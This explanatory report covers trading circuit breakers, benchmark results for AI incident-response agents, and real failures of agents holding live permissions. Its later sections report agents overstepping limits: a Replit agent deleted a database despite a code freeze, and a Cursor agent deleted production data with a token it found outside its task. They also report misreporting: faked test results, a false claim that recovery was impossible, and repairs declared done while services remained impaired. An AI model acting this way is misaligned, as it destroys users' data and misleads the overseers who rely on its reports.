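Circuit breakers already stop trading in an emergency without a decision by a person or an AI agent. If these halts usually prevent the worst losses, markets need AI agents that act on their own less. But people may hurry to sell before a halt starts, just as depositors may hurry to take out money before a bank limits withdrawals.

### How the US halts work

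The market-wide circuit breakers follow the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. During trading hours, a computer compares the index every second with the previous day's close. If the index has fallen 7%, all trading in US shares and share options stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops trading for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. The exchanges describe these rules in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which they wrote with advice from large trading firms.

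Individual stocks have price bands. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains that each band is centred on the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. The band extends 5% either way for most large companies and 10% for most smaller ones. If a large company's average is $25, nobody can trade its shares below $23.75 or above $26.25. If the cheapest offer to sell stays at $23.75 for 15 seconds, a five-minute trading pause begins.

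The 15-second wait filters out most false alarms. In 2025, stocks reached the edge of their band 97,195 times, but only 10,763 pauses followed. In the other cases, someone accepted the offer or the seller withdrew it, and trading continued.

Because the band moves with the price, it catches sudden drops but can miss steady ones. A large stock that fell 1% a minute could lose almost a tenth of its value in ten minutes without touching its lower band, since the five-minute average would be falling too. The market-wide breaker measures from the previous day's close, so it catches slower falls, but only when the whole market is falling.

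Moise and Flaherty (2017), two SEC economists, found in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* that prices returned to the band they had left after a pause. This suggests that many pauses come from a brief shortage of buyers or sellers rather than from news. However, they found no fall in cancelled trades, their measure of obvious pricing errors, compared with the simpler single-stock pauses that US regulators hurriedly introduced after the 2010 flash crash.

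### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

Worries about Greek government debt had already pushed US share prices down by the afternoon of May 6, 2010. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company owned a lot of shares and was selling the contracts to protect itself against a further fall in the market.

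The company used a program designed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), which reprints the report's summary, says that the company had once made a similar sale partly by hand, with other programs that did consider price and time. The earlier sale took more than five hours to reach 75,000 contracts, while this one took 20 minutes.

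High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They rarely keep what they buy for long, and they were soon trading the contracts among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the mutual fund company's program sold faster, although hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts.

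The E-Mini fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. By 2:45:28, offers to buy it had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level. CME's software then paused trading for five seconds. According to CME's account, published by the SEC, the price had just dropped 12.75 points, or a little over 1%, in about half a second. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. The mutual fund company's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the rest by 2:51 while prices were rising.

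CME Group (2010) said that the pause ultimately led to the rally that restored the stock market that day. CME runs the exchange that paused trading, so it has an interest in crediting the pause, but the timing supports part of its claim. The E-Mini stopped falling at the pause even though the same large seller kept selling, which suggests that the pause interrupted the feedback between fast traders. This is only one case, though, and buyers might have returned anyway once prices were 5% lower.

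The pause also can't be credited with protecting individual shares, because their worst moments came after it. Many trading firms had their own automatic pauses, which stopped their buying at about 2:45. Staff then had to find out whether the prices were real or the data was faulty, and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades. Some feared a catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about yet. Some firms went back to trading by hand but couldn't keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume.

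With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, and the exchanges cancelled them that evening. A pause therefore seems to work better when everyone stops together, because a firm that stops by itself takes its offers to buy out of a market that is still open.

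CME also disputed how much blame the mutual fund company deserved. In a reply reposted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), CME pointed out that the company's contracts made up less than 9% of the volume while it was selling. The regulators' figures partly support this. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term investors on the selling side sold more than 80,000 contracts net, fewer than half of them through the program. A simple price limit in the program would have reduced the selling that afternoon but wouldn't have stopped it.

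The market-wide circuit breakers did not trip, because at the time they required a larger fall. According to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), the consensus afterwards was that they should have tripped. Regulators lowered the thresholds and based them on the S&P 500 instead of the Dow Jones index, which covers far fewer companies.

### August 24, 2015: halts that slowed the recovery

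The new thresholds failed their first serious test. On the morning of August 24, 2015, the most heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell 7.8% within five minutes of the open, but the 7% breaker didn't trip. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) examined what went wrong. Many New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) stocks opened late, partly because the exchange still opened some of them by hand. By 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, according to the SEC figures in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The official index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest, so it never showed a fall of more than 5.2%.

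The single-stock halts had the opposite problem. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that they tripped 1,278 times, 1,058 of them in exchange-traded funds (ETFs) and similar products. An ETF owns a collection of shares, and its own shares trade on an exchange. Normally, if the ETF gets cheaper than the shares it owns, traders buy the ETF and sell those shares until the two prices match. That morning many of the shares hadn't started trading, so traders couldn't tell what the ETFs were worth, and few wanted to buy them.

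One ETF paused 11 times, according to the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), so its investors couldn't trade it for at least 55 minutes. Of all the halts that day, 60% came while prices were rising, according to Nadig's *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* (2015), so the rules held back the recovery more often than the fall.

Market participants who commented to the SEC blamed the design of the bands. The bands were twice as wide at the open, so an ETF could fall in bigger steps than it could climb back later. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* adds that NYSE Arca, which listed many of the ETFs, also limited how far their prices could move when they reopened, which may have caused further halts. But participants also said the bands had prevented a significant number of plainly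 mistaken trades. The late opening of NYSE stocks can't explain everything, because an ETF that held none of them also became far too cheap.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% move in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

China's stock market circuit breaker tripped on January 4 and again on January 7, 2016. HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016) reports that on the second day, Shanghai halted trading at 9:42 and was due to resume at 9:57. A further HKEX notice announced that trading had stopped for the day from 9:58, so investors had about a minute to trade after the first halt.

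China's securities regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days. A spokesman said the circuit breaker wasn't the main reason for the slump but its negative effect had outweighed the positive, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Analysts thought the two thresholds were too low and too close together. They were two percentage points apart, compared with six in the US. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), from a research institute at the Bank of Finland, notes that the rule would have stopped trading 20 times in the previous summer.

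### The rush to sell before a halt

After the first halt on January 7, anyone in Shanghai who needed to sell that day had good reason to sell immediately, because another small fall would close the market. Each sale brought that closure nearer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models mathematically how a trading halt can push prices down before it begins. In the model, the more optimistic investors borrow money to buy more shares. This is safe enough while they can sell quickly, but they cannot sell during a halt, and a large loss could then leave them unable to repay. They therefore sell shares to reduce their borrowing before the halt, and the more pessimistic investors will buy those shares only at a lower price.

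Investors can anticipate a trading halt. As the price nears the threshold, they react more strongly to each piece of bad news because it makes a halt more likely. Prices swing more and trading increases, so the market is more likely to hit the threshold than it would be without a circuit breaker. Chen and colleagues report that market data support these predictions.

In the basic model the market stays shut until the end of the day, as it did under China's 7% rule. A 15-minute halt is much milder, because a fund that needs cash can still sell afterwards. The rush to sell should therefore be weaker in the US until the market nears the 20% threshold, which it has never reached under the current rules. Evidence from actual trading is more limited. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that one version of the effect grew six-fold as the index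 came within 3% of a market-wide halt, but the paper used a small group of stocks, which were rising towards a price ceiling.

### Four halts in March 2020

The US breakers tripped four times in ten days as the coronavirus spread. Each time it was the 7% halt.

| Date | Time of the halt | S&P 500 at the close, compared with the previous close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
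| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | Down 12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed below the level at which it had halted. The halts may still have worked, because they are meant to give people 15 minutes to think and can't undo bad news. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to calm the market without doing harm. Price swings soon eased after each halt, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt ending. But the group consisted of the exchanges that run the circuit breakers, advised by firms that trade on those exchanges.

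*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed results. Prices swung more just after trading resumed, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading increased, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen furthest. Hui Chen, one of the economists who developed the model of the magnet effect, questioned in an MIT Sloan article whether the market needed so many pauses during a shock to the real economy.

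These four days are a poor test of the magnet effect, because three of the halts came within six minutes of the open, after heavy selling overnight. On March 16 the halt came after one second, before most of the stocks in the index had opened. March 18 is a better test because prices fell for two hours before the halt. In the last five minutes before the halt, prices swung more than usual, as the model predicts. But between 12:50 and 12:55 the amounts on offer at the best prices were about as large as in January for most types of stock, so there is little sign that buyers had withdrawn.

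The halts also depended partly on people. CME didn't receive the stock market's automatic halt messages, so its staff waited for the announcement on a conference call and then stopped the related futures by hand. This took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the gaps. The delay was tolerable because the staff had nothing to decide once they heard the announcement.

### A market with no common halt

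Crypto exchanges don't share a circuit breaker. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) describes the $19 billion crash of October 10, 2025, which began when the US government announced large new tariffs on Chinese imports. Liquidation is also a fixed rule, but it speeds up a fall in prices, whereas a circuit breaker pauses trading. It forces sales as prices fall, and those sales push prices down further and cause more liquidations.

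When prices fall too fast, an exchange may be unable to close a losing position before the trader owes more than the collateral is worth. An insurance fund covers the difference. That night the liquidations used up insurance funds, and several exchanges turned to auto-deleveraging at once, according to *Autodeleveraging* (2025). In auto-deleveraging, an exchange closes winning traders' positions so that it no longer owes them money it can't collect from the losers. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) found that the exchange Hyperliquid closed about $2.05 billion of positions this way that day, much of it within a few minutes. Traders who had bet on a fall to protect other holdings could lose that protection in the middle of the crash.

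A halt across all exchanges might have prevented liquidations at the worst prices. But offers on Binance took most of an hour to return, so a second wave might have followed a 15-minute halt. A halt on only one exchange would have sent sellers to the others. The crash shows that fixed rules can do a lot of damage without a halt, but we can't tell from it how much of that damage a halt would have prevented.

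### What an AI agent could add

The clearest potential use for AI is telling a faulty data feed from real news. On August 24, 2015, the official index was down about 5% while a fund that tracks it was down almost 8%. An AI agent could have concluded from the gap that the index was out of date, but a fixed rule could have compared the same two numbers.

AI could do more in the trading firms. In 2010 their staff needed several minutes to check the data and look for news of a disaster, and buyers stayed away in the meantime. Software that did both checks in seconds might have brought some of the buyers back sooner. The software wouldn't need any power over the halt or the firm's trades, so this use fits the broad version of human-led response.

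An agent might also choose a better length for each pause. Five seconds was enough for the E-Mini in 2010, but a committee that advised US regulators warned that it might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Five minutes was too short for some ETFs in 2015, which halted again almost as soon as they reopened. Exchanges have found a simpler solution, which is to extend a halt automatically when orders are unbalanced. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* lists this among its changes after August 2015. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests another fixed rule, triggering halts based on how volatile prices are instead of how far they have fallen. In its model, this weakens the magnet effect.

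Halting the market before a crash would be harder, even for a capable agent. Before some crashes, each price move starts to resemble the previous one more closely, a sign that the market is recovering more slowly from small shocks. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) reports that this sign was present before five of seven crypto crashes but absent before those of February and October 2025, which both followed sudden tariff news. An agent that read the news could have reacted quickly, but other traders' agents could have done the same.

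An agent with discretion over halts would also take away a rule that everyone can predict. Traders know what a 7% fall will do and how long the halt will last, so they can plan for it. Firms told regulators that during the flash crash they hadn't known which trades the exchanges would cancel, and that this uncertainty affected their willingness to keep buying and selling. The SEC responded by making the cancellation rules more objective. If an AI could stop the market at any moment without a fixed trigger, firms might withdraw earlier, and those who lost money would want to know why it had stopped trading at that price. The kill switch for faulty AI that the Bank of England is considering would raise the same problem.

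An exchange could avoid most of this by keeping the public threshold and letting an agent decide only whether a pause should last five minutes or ten. Traders would still know when a halt would start and the latest time it could end. But this would probably improve little on today's automatic extensions unless the agent could predict when buyers were ready to return much more accurately than an exchange can from a count of unfilled orders.

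Fixed halts are less helpful in a cyber breach. A trading pause works because many people who stop trading will buy again if they have time to think and the price is low enough. An intruder uses the time to try another route, as the agents at Hugging Face did, so ending a breach also requires diagnosing it correctly.

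## How often AI agents diagnose and repair incidents correctly

An AI agent that responds to an incident has to find the cause, choose a remedy and carry it out without doing new damage. Researchers have tested these abilities mostly in computer operations, the work of keeping online services running. They set up a copy of a service, break it and give an agent the job of the engineer on call. The agent reads the same kinds of logs and uses many of the same commands as it would in a breach, but these aren't tests of breach response because there is no intruder.

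### Finding the cause

In IBM's *ITBench* (2025), an early test with 102 scenarios, agents built on the leading models of the time resolved 11.4% of the outages and completed 25.2% of the tasks for security officers.

A newer version, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), tests only diagnosis. The agent gets a recorded snapshot of a failing system, including alerts, logs and a map of how the parts connect, and has to list the parts that caused the failure. Claude Opus 4.7 led in May 2026 with 47%. GPT-5.6 Sol leads a later ranking, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, with 56.2%.

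An agent scores zero on an outage if it misses any of the true causes. Otherwise its score is the share of its listed causes that are correct, so an agent that names both causes of an outage plus one part that wasn't at fault gets 67%. GPT-5.6 Sol's 56.2% is therefore not the share of outages it diagnosed, and it isn't comparable with the original 11.4%, which is the share of outages resolved.

Longer investigations didn't give better answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%. Models that kept searching tended to list symptoms as causes. In a breach, an agent that did this might isolate healthy machines along with the infected ones.

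*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 problems in live systems so that they could try something and watch what happened, which a snapshot doesn't allow. Each agent submitted a written diagnosis, which another model graded against a checklist, and then tried to repair the fault. Research programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were among those tested, helped fund the work.

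Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running on the model Sonnet 4.6, diagnosed 72.6% of the problems correctly. When the researchers added harmless disturbances, such as unrelated parts restarting, this fell to 62.6%. All the agents tended to blame the first plausible oddity they found. In several cases they found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it didn't fit their explanation. When the fault was a failing disk, two of the agents blamed the application in every run and never proposed examining the disk.

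The highest diagnosis scores come from *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026), in which the best models named the faulty service up to 99.7% of the time. But the test system was a small demonstration shop, and every fault was one of eight kinds in one of six services. A company searching for an intruder may have to consider thousands of machines.

An agent can also name the right cause without having the evidence for it. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a test called Cloud-OpsBench, in which agents found the right cause 76% of the time but had a complete chain of evidence only 38% of the time. This matters for after-action analysis because an investigator can't report a cause to a regulator without evidence for it.

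### Choosing the remedy

Qi and colleagues gave models the records of 302 incidents and asked them to choose a remedy, consisting of an action and its target. A remedy counted as valid if it was on a list drawn up for that incident. The strongest models found the faulty service in at least 91.4% of incidents but chose a valid remedy in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when a model had identified both the right service and the kind of fault, it chose an invalid remedy at least 39.5% of the time. For example, a model might find that a service can no longer look up the addresses of other services, and then propose restarting the service, which doesn't fix the lookup.

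Qi and colleagues also tested a fixed table that assigns one remedy to each kind of fault. Given the correct diagnosis every time, the table produced a valid remedy in 59.9% of incidents. The best model chose a valid remedy in 60.5% of the incidents it had diagnosed correctly, so it was barely better than a simple rule at this step. However, the study covered only models from five Chinese developers, and its list of valid remedies may omit some that would have worked.

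Agents did better when they could act and see the result. In SREGym, agents that had diagnosed a problem correctly repaired it 68% to 89% of the time, and agents with the wrong diagnosis still repaired it 22% to 62% of the time. The latter sometimes succeeded by applying the usual fix for a familiar symptom without understanding the problem, and sometimes by noticing that the failure was still there and trying something else.

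Some repair scores overstate the agents' ability because the test is too easy to pass. Clark and colleagues reused problems from ITBench and from Microsoft's AIOpsLab, where a repair passes if every service is running afterwards, and one agent repaired 83% of them. But a script that only keeps restarting things can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, because the restart clears the alert without removing the fault.

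### Repairing a live system

Incident-Arena is a much stricter test. Fu and colleagues broke three business applications, including an online shop and a workplace chat service, in 20 different ways while simulated users kept using them. The agent had an hour and could read logs and performance figures, but it could change only certain things. To pass, it had to bring speed and error rates back to normal and leave protected data intact, and the repair had to hold after a restart or a repeat of whatever set off the fault.

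OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, about 64% at its best setting. It averaged 59% across all its settings, compared with 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 26% for the two weakest models. Letting models reason for longer hardly helped. Across the eight models with comparable settings, the pass rate rose from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled.

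Agents made their first correct change after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 55% of runs they made every change in the reference solution, but 41% of those runs still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent declared the job finished while the service was still impaired, often by a backlog or duplicate records that the fault had left behind. In nearly all the others, the agent broke a safety rule, for example by correcting a database setting and then raising it past its limit.

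Agents that left the system alone after the full fix passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that kept making changes. Some of the second group may have had harder problems, but the gap still suggests a simple safeguard. Anyone setting limits in advance could withdraw the agent's permission to make changes once it has made the planned ones, while other software monitors whether the service recovers.

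*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise concluded from 12 infrastructure tasks that immediate recovery is an incomplete measure of an agent's ability. A company that judged its agent by whether the alert stopped would count many of these failures as successes.

Repair becomes far harder when faults overlap. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) injected about 60 faults into a live system in an hour, with around six active at any time. Every two minutes, the agent had 110 seconds to read the alerts and act. The researchers removed each fault, usually after four to twelve minutes, and counted a repair only if the agent had finished it by then.

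A runbook, a set of fixed rules with no AI, had the highest repair rate, at 2.4%. It also came second on the overall score, with 33.5 out of 100. That score covers grouping alerts and locating faults as well as repairing them. The top scorer, with 41.3, used ordinary rules to group the alerts and then asked a model for a diagnosis and a plan. As the load grew, most of the AI agents wrote many more incident reports but did not take many more actions.

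These figures probably understate what the best agents can do. Tian and colleagues used two cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and the full test had 60 separate faults in an hour, which few companies face. One of the agents handled 16.7% of faults from start to finish when there were only five, 6.7% when there were ten, and none in the full test. The shorter tests differed in other ways too, so the number of faults may not explain the whole drop.

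People can do much better than this, at least on familiar systems. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a database repair test in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios and the best automated method repaired 17.9%. The administrators were working in their own specialty, so we can't infer from this result how people and agents would compare in an emergency involving several kinds of systems at 3 a.m.

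### Security agents on paper

The security research is further from a real emergency. In *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, Gao, Hammar and Li (2026) built an agent that uses a small model to read logs and alerts from an attack and plan the whole response, from containment to restoring service. The agent simulates the possible results of several actions before choosing each one. The paper reports that its plans led to recovery up to 23% faster than plans from three larger models, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3.

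"Faster" here refers to a score based on the number of actions in a plan, not to minutes. Each action counted as one unit of time, plus an extra unit if another model, GPT-5.2, classified it as unnecessary. A plan that never reached recovery counted as 20 units. The result therefore shows that the agent's plans were shorter and had fewer steps that GPT-5.2 classified as unnecessary. The share of plans that failed was similar for all four models. The agent worked from four sets of recorded attacks, and nobody carried out its plans on a live network.

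The agent also took about 20 minutes to produce a five-action plan. That may be fast enough to evict an intruder who has been inside for days, but at Binance most of the money would have been gone before the plan was ready.

*Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (Sleeba C and Nath, 2026) examines AI advice in the first hour after an attack, when the person at the scene may be a police officer with little technical training. The paper is mainly a survey of other work, but it includes one small demonstration in which the model DeepSeek was asked five versions of the same question about whether to switch off a computer that might have ransomware. DeepSeek recommended switching it off in three answers and advised against it in two. The paper treats leaving the computer on as correct, because switching it off can destroy evidence and encryption keys held in memory.

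Five questions to one model can't establish an error rate, but the demonstration does reveal a risk when people lead the response. A hurried person will ask once, in whatever words come to mind, and can't know that another phrasing would have brought the opposite advice. Official advice on this point also conflicts, so a responder who checked it might not find a clear answer.

### How errors build up over several steps

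In SREGym, Claude Code correctly diagnosed 72.6% of the problems and repaired 83.6% of those, so it got both right in the same run 60.7% of the time.

A full response to an incident takes more steps than isolating one laptop. Suppose it takes ten steps, each depending on the one before, and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time. The agent would get all ten right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Isolating a laptop takes one or two steps, so the same agent would succeed at least 90% of the time.

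Checking and rollback can recover much of this loss. Suppose separate software checks each step and catches 80% of the errors, and the agent undoes each step where an error is caught and tries it once more. Its chance of getting a step right rises from 95% to 98.8% (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95). The table gives the result over ten steps, along with two less favourable cases.

| Arrangement | Chance of getting ten steps right |
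|---|---|
| No checking | 60% |
| A check catches 80% of errors and the agent retries once | 89% |
| The same, but three of the ten steps can't be undone | 79% |
| The same check, but only half the retries work | 74% |

The last row may be the most realistic, because an agent that failed because it misunderstood the problem will often misunderstand it again. If the first diagnosis is wrong, all ten steps may go wrong together, and checking each one separately won't help much.

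SREGym offers some evidence that rollback helps. Stratus, a research agent that undoes a failed repair and tries again, had the highest repair rate at 78.5%, although it diagnosed fewer problems correctly than Claude Code did with the same model. Clark and colleagues attribute its repair rate to the undo feature. Stratus made 3.8 attempts on average when its diagnosis was wrong, about twice as many as when the diagnosis was right, and during a breach each extra attempt gives the intruder more time.

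An agent shouldn't be the only one to check its work. Agents made only some of the necessary changes in 595 runs of the Incident-Arena tasks with several faults, and they declared the repair complete in 549 of those runs.

### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests always contain a fault, so leaving the system alone is never the right answer, and an agent that acts on every alarm loses no points for it. The scores therefore overstate how well agents recognize when nothing is wrong, which they must do to avoid false containment. The high false-positive rates in the test cited by Tech Trenches suggest that the scores may hide this weakness. Fu and colleagues list one recent test, ORCA-bench, that includes 195 cases with nothing wrong.

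Researchers also usually give the agents working logs and measurements, which a real incident may not provide. The intruders at Hugging Face, for example, filled their logs with nonsense. Even harmless disturbances lowered Claude Code's rate of correct diagnosis by ten percentage points, so missing or falsified logs would probably lower it more.

Most repair scores probably overstate how well agents would handle breaches, because an intruder may react to the repair, unlike a broken database setting. Sleeba C and Nath cite a study in which models scored 70% to 89% on security knowledge but only 20% to 40% in complex contests with an adversary. Those contests included attacking as well as defending, so the drop is only a rough guide.

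Agents also score lower on unfamiliar failures. On the 13 SREGym problems with kinds of failure that earlier tests lacked, Stratus got both the diagnosis and the repair right 18% of the time, compared with 64% on the problems from older tests. Claude Code scored 28%, compared with 61%. Agents can also be at a disadvantage in these tests because they are new to the system. A company could give its own agent years of incident reports and a description of what each server does, which should raise its score on ordinary failures.

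The tests may also require more than a real response does. Responders can often stop a breach from spreading without knowing its cause, so a score for complete repair understates how well an agent could isolate a machine. Some scores are already out of date. The top score on ITBench-AA has risen by nine points since May, and the models tested on SREGym date from early 2026.

### What the scores justify

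The scores support using AI agents for analysis during an emergency, which the broad version of human-led response would allow. An agent that diagnoses correctly about seven times in ten can save an analyst a lot of searching, provided it also supplies its evidence so that the analyst can spot the wrong diagnoses.

These results don't support leaving an agent alone to repair a complicated system. Even GPT-6 Astra failed more than a third of the time in Incident-Arena, and many of the unsuccessful repairs there worked at first but didn't last. Agents can also do harm, and in SRE-Marathon 6 of the 18 combinations of agent and model left users worse off than having no agent. One of them increased the disruption by half. Small differences on this measure mean little, because one agent that seems to have changed nothing still scored 7% better than no agent.

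The case for letting agents act on a short list of tasks is more indirect, since none of these tests scored containment separately. Short tasks have fewer steps that can go wrong, and reversible steps can be undone. In the tests by Qi and Tian, agents also had little or no advantage over fixed rules in choosing or carrying out a remedy. A company could therefore use an agent to diagnose the problem, a fixed table to select a small action, and separate software to check the result. This would give up some flexibility, but these results suggest that the flexibility adds little.

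Low reliability doesn't always rule out immediate action. In the earlier example based on Binance, software should act on any alarm with more than about a 3% chance of being real. If the software stopped the theft only 60% as effectively, the threshold would rise to just 5%, because the losses from waiting were so large. This assumes a failed attempt does no extra damage, which is reasonable for pausing a wallet but not for rebuilding the signing service.

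None of these tests involves a market. ITBench has "financial operations" tasks, but they concern the cost of running computers. The repair scores are relevant to the computers that exchanges and brokers run, so a broker should hesitate before letting an agent repair its order system alone during a crash. They provide very little evidence about whether an agent should sell. Nobody can rerun the crash without the sale to see whether selling was a mistake, and because trades generally stand, the agent can't undo a bad trade and try again.

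The test results for diagnosis apply better to market crashes. In the 2010 flash crash, trading firms had to find out whether their price feeds were faulty, which is much like the problems in these tests. But if an agent mistakenly judged a faulty feed to be sound, the firm would resume trading on false prices.

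## How AI agents with real permissions have failed

A bad repair that would only lower an AI agent's score in a benchmark can destroy a company's data on a live system, and several agents have made such mistakes. The best-documented cases come from software development and computer operations, not breach response or trading. They are still relevant because the agents could change or delete live systems, as an emergency responder often must. Researchers have also shown that an attacker can trick a responding agent into doing damage by planting false evidence.

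### A database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, but it deleted his live database. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent reportedly produced fake data and test results.

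The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state. He tried, and it worked, according to his posts in LatestLY. The Stack says he reversed the damage within a couple of hours. Someone who believed the agent might have started rebuilding from nothing. In a ransomware attack, such a mistake could be very expensive, because a company that thinks its backups are gone has more reason to pay the ransom.

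The agent could delete live data because Replit didn't keep the live database separate from the development database. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit then began separating them automatically and worked on a planning-only mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. The separation doesn't depend on the agent following instructions, as the code freeze did.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. That is poor evidence of the cause, because a model produces such an explanation afterwards, and the explanation can sound right without describing what led to the action. The log of commands is a better source for after-action analysis.

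### Amazon's 13-hour outage

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard.

In *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, Landymore quotes a senior AWS employee who told the newspaper that engineers had let an AI agent "resolve an issue without intervention". The agent had the same permissions as an operator, and the engineers didn't get the second person's approval that they normally would. Of the three deletions, this one is therefore the closest to an emergency response. Deleting and rebuilding is a normal repair, and Hugging Face's staff did it to a third of their infrastructure. But it is a bad choice when customers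 are using the system and the fault is small enough to fix in place.

Amazon disputes the newspaper's account and blames "misconfigured access controls". It says the disruption affected one service, which shows customers what they spend, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. It also calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. Amazon says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and The Decoder reports that the company called the involvement of AI a coincidence.

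Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the settings. But both explanations can be true, because the settings allowed the agent to delete the environment and the agent chose to do so. An engineer with the same access could have made the same choice, though one who knew the system would probably have thought of the customers first. Amazon has since required a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems. This requirement doesn't settle who was at fault, because it protects against careless engineers as well as careless agents.

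### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells booking software to car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database on April 24, 2026. The agent, Cursor running the Claude Opus 4.6 model, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the service meant for testing.

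The agent found that some login details didn't match, and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database and the backups stored with it. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked.

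Crane had created the token only to manage web addresses, but it also let anyone who held it delete data. He complains that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that customers could already limit a token to one project or one environment, such as staging, but that the process for creating a token didn't make this obvious.

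The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, which took seconds, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway's chief executive stepped in on Sunday evening, according to Upsun, a competitor. The recovery took about two days, and Abdelwahab says that PocketOS got everything back.

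Railway's website already let people undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the command the agent used had no such delay. Railway has since added one. With it, the same wrong guess would have caused PocketOS a short outage instead of a weekend of disruption.

Eleven days before, a Railway customer had made nearly the same mistake, apparently without an AI agent. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, a post on Railway's help forum, the customer explained that they had been trying to repair a service that wouldn't start. They used the same command and deleted the wrong volume, which held their live data. Under a duplicate of the post, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The command was dangerous for anyone in a hurry, but Crane's agent also had to search for a token before it could make the mistake.

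### Agents that answer the first call

Boris Tane, who founded a company based on the idea, wants AI agents to respond first whenever a service fails and to page a person only for problems the agents can't solve. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this to work in many cases, but predicts that an agent will eventually meet a failure that is too hard for it, try to repair it anyway and make it much worse. The people who take over will have to understand the original fault and everything the agent changed, perhaps while the agent is still making changes.

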